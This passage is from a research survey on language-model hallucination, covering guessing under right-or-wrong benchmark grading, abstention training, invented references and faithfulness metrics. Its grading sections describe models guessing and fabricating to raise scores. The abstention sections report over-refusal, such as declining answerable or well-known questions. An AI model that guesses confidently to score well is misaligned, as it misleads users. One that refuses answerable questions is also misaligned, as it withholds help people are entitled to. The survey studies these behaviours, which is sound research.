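The traces became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and did not seem consistently better reasoned. The trained model often just produced the right answer earlier in the trace. The training may therefore have improved recall more than reasoning. It also gave the model no reason to abstain, because wrong answers and admissions of ignorance both received no reward. Ma and Hewitt report only right answers, so their results do not show whether wrong answers became more or less common.

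### Reasoning models that hallucinate more

OpenAI (2025) reported high hallucination rates for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in the safety report (system card) it published with them in April 2025. One test, PersonQA, asked about publicly known facts about people. The last column of the table shows the share of questions that the model answered neither correctly nor incorrectly, presumably mostly abstentions.

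| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its smaller size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. It observed that o3 made more claims than the older o1, both true and false, but could not fully explain the difference. The figures fit that observation, as o3 answered 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1 did, with right answers up 12 points and wrong answers up 17.

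All three models reason before answering, so we cannot tell from these rates whether reasoning causes hallucination. Other studies compared reasoning models with related models that do not reason. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested two such pairs on prompts that call for long answers and measured precision, the share of claims that are true. QwQ-32B's precision was 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but it gave more detail. DeepSeek-R1 had lower precision than DeepSeek-V3 and gave less detail, so making more claims does not explain its lower precision.

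The models in each pair also differ in their post-training, which seems to matter a lot. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models hallucinated more after reinforcement learning without first training on example reasoning traces, and also after training only on another model's traces. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), combining both kinds of training can reduce hallucination, while reinforcement learning tends to make models abstain less.

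The amount of reasoning seems to matter less. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on things that do not exist and found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but more reasoning did not raise the rate further. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. However, at the medium and high settings the model often reached the token limit before finishing, which makes the comparison less reliable.

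Most of these results do not contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues, who kept the model the same and measured right answers. The studies that found more hallucination compared differently trained models and measured wrong answers. A model that abstains less can give more right answers and more wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1's long answers are harder to reconcile with a general benefit from reasoning, but its training changed along with its reasoning.

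### Results since o3

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 36% for o4-mini, down from 48% in April. Accuracy was still 36%. OpenAI warns in its system cards that figures for released models may come from later versions, which could explain the change.

The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same month, uses SimpleQA and tests of longer answers, but not PersonQA. The table shows some of the SimpleQA results without web access.

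| SimpleQA | Reasons first? | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46% | 47% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22% | 26% |

The last two models both reason before answering, and they recalled about the same number of facts. But o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, almost entirely because it abstained less often. This is strong evidence that models can reason without hallucinating at a high rate.

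In tests of longer answers, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web browsing. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main, 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. Because the models could browse the web, these percentages reflect how well they search as well as what they recall.

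More recent tests are harder to compare with PersonQA. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, so the improvement did not depend on longer reasoning.

Claude Mythos 5.1 showed the same pattern as o3. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score, which accounts for both, was about the same.

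On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions correctly at its three highest reasoning settings. Its net scores (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) were 64, 65 and 67, so it answered about 12–13% of the questions wrongly at each setting. Across these settings, more reasoning slightly improved recall without adding false answers.

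Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, whereas OpenAI divides by all questions. By Artificial Analysis's definition, o3's rate on PersonQA would be 80% instead of 33%.

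## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Hallucination here means a false statement about the world. A model that lacks a fact, or fails to recall it, can avoid hallucinating by saying it does not know. Developers can teach this in post-training, and they have partly succeeded. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, declines by default in a chat unless it recognizes the name in the question. But chatbots still guess, and neither missing knowledge nor failed recall explains why.

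### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. Developers judge their models by similar exams, called benchmarks, and most of these count only right answers.

The proof that guessing pays takes a few lines. Suppose a grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and always gives an abstention 0. If a model believes that an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for giving that answer is

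p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". At least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, so giving that answer scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. This holds regardless of how the model works, and it applies to a model with a search engine whenever the search fails to find the answer.

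Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) if only right answers count. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, but the rating guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers, and this slightly increases the benefit of guessing.

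Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests will not solve the problem, because abstaining lowers a model's score on almost every major benchmark. A new test that rewards abstaining would leave those penalties in place. They contrast this with chatbots' overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a reply, which a single test can fix because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores.

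The proof is about scores, so it explains how models behave only if scores influence training. Sometimes the influence is direct. When Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b to recall facts, for instance, their reward gave no credit for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. More often it is indirect, because developers compare training methods partly by their benchmark results. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how strong the pressure to guess is. Developers can evidently resist it, because gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered at a time when nearly all the benchmarks in the survey gave no credit for doing so.

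### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost points and to tell the model how much. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

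p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and loses by answering when it is below. The table shows what happens to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
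| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The first row shows ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The September 2025 text of the paper lists a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the model's expected score whenever it was more than two-thirds sure.

India's JEE entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and some hallucination tests have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to the usual practice. The first is to state the confidence threshold for answering in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a model's score depends partly on whether its level of caution happens to suit that penalty. If the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers. The second change is to add such penalties to the major benchmarks, including SWE-bench, instead of confining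 them to separate hallucination tests.

This second change suits some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis (2025), announcing its own factual test, also argues that leaving errors unpenalized encourages models to attempt every question. But it distinguishes factual questions, where a model should never make up an answer, from tasks such as programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run doubtful code and discard it if it fails, but a reader often has no quick way to check a date or a reference.

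The three grades also simplify what counts as a good answer. A model can express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking what the user meant, and a long biography can contain one small error or twenty serious ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and defend the scheme as a practical improvement over using only two grades. The scheme also assumes that a model can judge how likely its answer is to be right. A simpler instruction, to answer only if it knew, did not stop DeepSeek-V3 from guessing Kalai's birthday.

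### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model's probabilities are fairly good estimates of how likely its answers are to be right, but GPT-4 lost some of this calibration during reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues attribute good calibration to the pretraining objective, which reinforcement learning replaces with other goals.

The loss of calibration matters because these probabilities could help a system decide when to abstain. But the GPT-4 test offered only the options A to D, so it does not measure how readily the model says "I don't know". Restoring the base model's calibration would not stop it from guessing either. If a calibrated base model assigns equal probability to ten possible dates for someone's birthday, it generates each date a tenth of the time, so it always gives a date and is wrong nine times out of ten. For the same reason, the singleton-rate theorem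 predicts errors from calibrated base models.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want a different property, which they call behavioral calibration. A model has this property if, for any confidence threshold t given in the question, it answers when its confidence is above t and otherwise abstains. The model with ten equally likely dates would abstain at any threshold of 0.1 or higher. An evaluator can test for this without seeing any probabilities, by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking how the numbers of right and wrong answers change. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, at least about 90% of the answers the model gives should be right.

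According to Kalai and colleagues, several post-training methods make models less likely to repeat the conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that base models pick up from their training text. Whether post-training helps or harms depends on the training examples and on which answers are rewarded.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that training on such answers causes hallucination, although it may decrease at first. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and investigated its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In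 both papers, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues asked a model each question several times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model was right every time and unknown if it was never right, and they discarded the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Their main results come from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, and two larger models showed the same trends.

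In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no such fall when the researchers fine-tuned it only on known facts, so learning the unknown facts caused the errors, not fine-tuning itself.

The researchers also tried updating only some of the model's weights:

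| Weights updated | Facts used | New facts learned | Accuracy on test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known only | None to learn | 95.8% |
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | Known and unknown | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention blocks only | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |

When training changed only the attention blocks, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept its old ones. This fits the evidence that feed-forward blocks store much of a model's information about a subject. A developer who only wants to change how a model responds could leave the feed-forward blocks unchanged.

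A developer who also wants to add facts can use self-distillation. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then continued training on all the facts with a penalty for departing from the copy's probabilities:

loss = loss on the example answers + λ × distance from the frozen copy's probabilities

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, which was 1 in the main experiment. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and its accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak.

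#### Interference between similar names

One common explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer even when it lacks the information, because every training example contains an answer. Another is that learning new facts makes the model lose old ones when it runs out of capacity. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations with invented facts involving two kinds of names. Some resembled real names, such as "Bergadena", a fictional city in Greece, and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42".

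When the new facts used names like Bergadena, the model forgot facts about real cities such as Milan, and the damage grew sharply with the number of new facts. When they used random codes instead, it forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. This counts against both explanations, because under either one the form of the names should have made little difference. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

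This is good evidence about facts a model had already learned, but not much evidence about guessing on unfamiliar subjects. Training on a million coded places might well have made a model more likely to answer questions about places it had never encountered, and the test would not have detected the change.

The damage was also smaller in a more realistic setting. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, but only 2.6 points below where it had started. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above where it had started, and the responses were slightly better in an automated comparison. On this evidence, ordinary fine-tuning may cause some errors about known facts, but not very many.

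### Can models tell what they know?

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some information about what it knows. The features that respond to unfamiliar names, and the probes that distinguish right from wrong answers, suggest that models have this information. They do not establish whether models use it when answering.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models write true sentences, change one detail to make each false, and then judge both versions. For example, a true sentence described Paul Mounsey as a musician from Scotland, and the false version changed Scotland to Ireland. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified only 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, it identified 58.2%, and about 84% of the sentences it flagged were false. The gain fits the evidence that reasoning helps models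 recall stored facts.

Detection also depended on the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected more than 80% of the falsehoods about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It did better on popular subjects, with a correlation of 0.57 between popularity and the share it detected. A model is therefore worst at checking its own answers about obscure facts, which it is also most likely to get wrong.

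These figures come from old models, and the false sentences were made artificially by altering a word. When the researchers blanked out that word and had the model fill it in, it chose the false word only 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance, so most of the test sentences contained mistakes the model would not have made by itself. Its own mistakes are probably harder for it to detect, because it already rates those answers as likely.

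More recent models differ widely in how often they admit ignorance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions about things that do not exist, events after the models' training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document in the prompt. Overall scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all the models could find information that a document did contain, so poor reading does not explain the low scores.

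The overall score combines three parts. The first is the share of questions on which the model abstains or hedges, and the second is the share on which it avoids a plain false statement. If a model abstains or hedges on 60 of 100 questions, answers 10 correctly and answers 30 wrongly, it scores 0.6 on the first part and 0.7 on the second. The third part measures whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers. Models that abstained more did not reliably score better on this part, so a cautious model can still be overconfident in the answers it gives.

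A model that declined every question would get full marks on the first two parts, while one that happened to know some of the obscure facts would lose marks on the first part for saying so. The test is good at exposing models that make things up, but it cannot show whether a model can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, because that would also require questions the model can answer. The researchers also excluded responses where the model reasoned before answering, so the scores may not reflect how reasoning models behave in normal use.

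### What training to abstain achieves and costs

It is easy to teach a model to abstain more often, but hard to make it abstain on the right questions. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat models both refused questions they could have answered and confidently answered questions they should have refused. In another study they cite, 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned to admit ignorance sometimes did better than base models ten times as large.

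A more precise approach is to remove from the example answers whatever the base model does not know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, developed such a method, called Recall Rewrite, and applied it to 3,468 conversations:

1. Another language model splits each example answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
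3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
4. The other language model rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

For Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the factual claims passed. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten conversations, asked it for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and checked each claim against the person's page. The table compares the result with three other versions of the model. One comes from an older method, UNITcut, which removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. Another is the assistant that Alibaba, the model's developer, released after its own much longer post-training. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

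| Version of Qwen3-4B | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | About 9,000 | 36.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | About 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | About 2,000 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's assistant | 243 | 6,100 | About 4,000 | 60.5% |

Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims, along with 2,500 supported ones. This trade is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about a third as much harm as a true claim does good. That seems likely for medical advice, but less likely for a list of ideas that somebody will check.

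The model gave fewer supported claims in total because it refused to write half of the biographies. The biographies it did write had about ten supported claims each, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues found that it refused almost exclusively where the ordinary version had hallucinated. However, a biography with false claims usually also has true ones, and a refusal removes both. On a second test of 500 varied subjects, refusals rose from 2 to 55, and some of the refused subjects were well known.

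The other two rows suggest the trade-off is not fixed. UNITcut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and lost almost no supported ones. Alibaba's assistant refused nearly as often as the Recall Rewrite model but gave more than twice as many supported claims. Its post-training differed in too many ways to identify the reason, but evidently a model can refuse often without giving short or empty answers to other questions.

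The choice of score can hide how often a model refuses to answer. FActScore, a common measure, averages the share of supported claims over all the biographies, and in this study a refusal counted as fully supported. Recall Rewrite raised the score from 34.1 to 76.4, but the average would have been about 52 without the 252 refusals.

### Current error rates on closed-book questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for the company Artificial Analysis that puts the grading argument into practice. The test's net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose for t = 0.5. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test counted towards version 4.2 of the company's overall ranking of models, so at least one prominent ranking has included a penalty for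 guessing.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 4.8 out of 100. A later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the same version, with 44. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version, v1.1, with 67.

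At that setting, Fable 5.2 was right on 79% of the questions and wrong on about 12%, with abstentions or partial answers on the rest. Its error rate depends heavily on what the wrong answers are divided by:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| All questions | About 12% |
| Questions answered either right or wrong | About 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | About 57% |

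Artificial Analysis calls the last of these the hallucination rate. It measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, and Fable 5.2 still does so more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting has the lowest rate on v1.1, 4%, which means it almost always abstains when it doesn't have the right answer.

A low rate by this definition does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, and the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%. A model that refused every question would score 0%. The rate for all questions, by contrast, can fall when a model learns more facts, even if it guesses just as readily about the rest.

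Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, at 67. Carbon's is no higher than 64, which means that it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. With the three-point penalty that corresponds to t = 0.75, Fable's score would fall to about 43, and Carbon would score higher if it had answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A user might prefer Fable if they can easily check its answers, and Carbon otherwise.

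### Invented references

References are a useful test of guessing because anyone can check whether a work exists. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models and report that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary on the study with the same title, describes the rate of invented references for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

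Queen and Zou repeated 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class a finding as expired if the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The finding on invented references has expired, but the original effect was 55%, so it could still be as large as 11%. They class the findings on hallucinations in niche fields and invented software packages as weakened, meaning the effects are smaller but still present.

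Results from medicine are much worse. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without web search, models fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of their responses, depending on the model. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. In the remaining third or so, the references were not fabricated, but not every detail was right.

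Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap. A model writing a literature review can choose works it recalls well, whereas the biomedical test asked for references to suit particular passages. The biomedical sample also included small open models, and among models from the same developer, the smallest produced the fewest references that the researchers could verify. The low rate for leading models on general reviews may therefore not hold for a specialist who needs a source for one specific claim.

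Fifty passages in the biomedical study involved a fabricated reference that had already appeared in the published literature. The models' references for these passages bore little resemblance to the published fabrications, with an average title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models evidently invented these references rather than repeating false ones from their training text.

Many invented references also get past the people who use the models. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references. These figures do not give an error rate for models, because the audit covers more than one year and people wrote many of the references without AI. The estimate also leaves out invented references that authors caught before posting their papers.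 Preprint servers and journals removed only a fraction of the rest.

The invented references disproportionately credited already prominent scholars. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it attributed a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy. A well-known name makes a false reference a more plausible continuation of the text, and more believable to a reader who might otherwise have checked it.

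## How is the faithfulness of generated text to its source measured?

In research on faithfulness, hallucination means content that the supplied source does not support, even if it is true. Checkers can compare the text with the source without researching the facts. But people sometimes disagree about what a source supports, and automatic measures have to reproduce their judgments. Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a separate sense, for whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer.

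### Human annotation of news summaries

For their 2020 study of one-sentence BBC summaries, Maynez and colleagues collected four systems' summaries of 500 articles, along with the introductory sentence the journalist had written for each article. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. They had strict instructions to ignore every other aspect of quality.

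The table shows the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Intrinsic errors misuse material from the article, while extrinsic ones add material from outside it. The last column combines the faithful summaries with the unfaithful ones that all three annotators judged true.

| Summary written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
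|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S, which also uses the article's topics | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S, without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S, with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| The journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not checked |

Annotators checked the systems' summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google to find out how much of the unsupported content was true. About one in ten of BertS2S's unfaithful summaries was true, compared with about one in thirty of PTGen's. These are low estimates, because a summary counted as true only if all the annotators agreed. BertS2S probably did better because it had learned some facts about the world in pretraining and could add them to its summaries.

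The journalists' own sentences failed the test about as often as the systems' summaries, though they were not necessarily wrong. Each sentence introduced its article, so it could contain facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. A journalist might also write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these sentences were true and did not check them. The data set uses them as reference summaries, so systems learn from them and researchers score systems' summaries by how closely they resemble them. A system can therefore score higher by adding details that its source does not contain.

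The high rates are partly due to this kind of summary. Ji and colleagues cite an evaluation of three other summarizers that found hallucinated content in only 25% of summaries. *FEQA* (2020) reports that summaries that kept close to the wording of their articles were much more faithful than the freely worded ones from models trained on the BBC data.

The ranking of systems also depends on whether one counts summaries with errors or the wrong words in them. Counting summaries gives one wrong word the same weight as a sentence that is wrong throughout. PTGen had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic errors than BertS2S, but its errors were longer. Annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for BertS2S.

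### Why word overlap misses unfaithful content

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers have long scored summaries automatically by comparing them with a reference summary written by a person. The usual measure is ROUGE, a family of scores for shared words and phrases. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

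Suppose the reference is "The council approved the bridge in March". The summary "The council rejected the bridge in March" shares six of its seven words with the reference and scores 0.86, although it reverses the decision. "Councillors gave the crossing their approval in March" is faithful but scores only 0.40. The formula gives "rejected" no more weight than "the", and it does not use the source.

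Real summaries show the same problem. For the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination, PTGen produced a summary in which a UKIP leader called Nigel Goldsmith had become mayor of London. The summary got his party, his first name and the outcome wrong, but its ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, higher than the average of 38.4 for BertS2S, the best system.

BERTScore, a later measure, compares words by their vectors inside a language model, so it can give credit for synonyms. But it still compares the summary with the reference rather than the source. Maynez and colleagues calculated how closely each measure's ranking of summaries matched the annotators' judgments of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

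### Scoring a summary claim by claim

A more direct method is to split the output into atomic claims, statements small enough to judge by themselves, and compare each one with the source. Suppose a local news article reads in full: "The council approved the bridge in March. Work starts next year." A model summarizes it as "The council approved a £4m bridge in March; work starts in 2027."

The summary contains four claims, and the verdict on one of them depends on when the article appeared:

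| Atomic claim | Article from 2026 | Article from 2025 | Undated article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a bridge | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The approval came in March | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The bridge costs £4m | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Work on the bridge starts in 2027 | Supported | Contradicted | Not supported |
| Share of claims supported | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

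The £4m is an extrinsic addition, though it may well be correct. The year has to be inferred from "next year", which means 2027 only in an article from 2026. If the model received the text without its date, the source gave it no basis for choosing 2027, even if that year was correct. An evaluator therefore needs to know exactly what was in the model's input, including any date at the top of the page.

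The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the summary. Adding the trivial claims "There is a council" and "There is a bridge" would raise the first score from 75% to 83%, although the summary is unchanged. Each claim must also make sense alone, so the evaluator has to write "work on the bridge" in the fourth one. If only completely faithful summaries pass, this one fails in all three cases because of the £4m.

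### Measures that generate questions

Instead of splitting a summary into claims, software can turn it into questions. Alex Wang, Kyunghyun Cho and Mike Lewis developed a measure of this kind, called QAGS, in 2020. It works in three steps:

1. Software picks out names and other noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions to which these are the answers.
2. Another model answers each question twice, once using the summary and once using the source.
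3. The score is the average word overlap between the two answers.

In the bridge example, one question might be "How much does the bridge cost?" The summary's answer is "£4m" and the source has none, so the measure detects the addition. Another might be "When does work start?" The summary's answer is "2027" and the source's is "next year". These share no words, so the summary loses credit even if the article is from 2026 and both answers mean the same year.

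QuestEval, from 2021, also generates questions from the source and answers them using the summary, which penalizes omissions. The summary "The council approved the bridge" contains nothing unsupported, but a question about when work starts can't be answered from it. QuestEval gives more weight to questions about important content, since a summary has to leave something out.

Maynez and colleagues tried their own version of the question method on the BBC summaries and found almost no correlation with human judgments (0.04). One problem was that the questions often missed the error. For a garbled summary that attributed a coal mine's collapse to the loss of a coal mine, the software generated the question "What type of mine has collapsed?" The summary and the article both gave the answer "Coal". The question model was also trained on text written by people, so it performed poorly on defective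 summaries, and errors at each step added up.

### Measures based on entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment classifier takes two texts and gives a probability for each of three labels: the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To measure faithfulness, researchers use the source as the first text and the summary as the second. If the source is the bridge article and the summary gives a cost of £4m, a good classifier should give "neither" the highest probability.

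Maynez and colleagues trained such a classifier on pairs of single sentences and applied it to whole articles and their summaries. Despite this mismatch, its scores correlated at 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, more than twice the correlation for ROUGE-1. The correlation with judgments of truth was only 0.26, as expected, because the classifier compares the summary only with the article.

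Entailment scores can also help select more faithful summaries. When the researchers used the classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone. The average ROUGE-1 score fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Training the classifier further on the annotators' judgments recovered about half of that loss and left faithfulness about the same.

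An entailment score used alone is easy to exploit, because an article always entails its own first sentence. A system that copied this sentence every time would get a perfect score even when the sentence was a poor summary. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend combining entailment with a measure such as ROUGE that compares the summary with a reference.

FactCC deals with the mismatch between sentences and documents by training a classifier on whole articles paired with single sentences. To create the training examples, its developers took sentences from the articles and made some of them false by swapping a name or number or adding a negation. They paraphrased others by translating them into another language and back. This produces plenty of data with little effort, but the artificial errors may differ from those a summarizer makes, such as adding a price that isn't in the article.

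SummaC keeps the sentence-level classifier and splits up the documents instead. In its simpler version, software calculates an entailment probability for every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest probability, then averages these:

score = average over summary sentences of (highest entailment probability from any source sentence)

This works when the support for each summary sentence is in one place. But suppose the bridge summary were "The council approved the bridge in March, and work starts next year." This is faithful, but neither source sentence alone entails it, so the score could be low. Splitting the summary into atomic claims first would solve this problem. It would not help with the claim that work starts in 2027, because that claim is supported only by the second sentence and the article's date together.

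### Trained claim checkers

Newer measures still use a model that compares a claim with a source, but they train it on more varied or more difficult examples. AlignScore, from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact checking. It divides a long source into passages of several hundred words, scores each sentence of the output against the passage that best supports it, and averages the sentence scores. Using whole passages can capture evidence that a comparison of single sentences would miss, but the method can still miss evidence split between two distant passages.

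MiniCheck, from 2024, addresses claims that depend on several sentences. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which no single sentence was enough to support a claim. Removing one of the necessary sentences produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to learn to combine evidence, for example to infer 2027 from "next year" and a date in 2026.

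Such checkers are small enough to run on every sentence a chatbot produces. Alansari and Luqman describe learned detectors in general as accurate but dependent on high-quality annotated examples. A checker trained mainly on news may do worse on contracts or technical manuals.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also check faithfulness without special training. The evaluator gives it the source, the output and instructions, and asks for a verdict on each claim or on the whole output. The instructions can state what counts as support, for instance whether the model may use the publication date to interpret "next year". The model can also explain its verdict, which makes mistakes easier to find.

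But a judge is also a language model, so it can misread the source or accept a claim because it recalls the claim from training. If the £4m bridge were famous, a judge might mark the price as supported for that reason. Judges may also favor output from models like themselves, which is one reason to average verdicts from judge models made by different companies.

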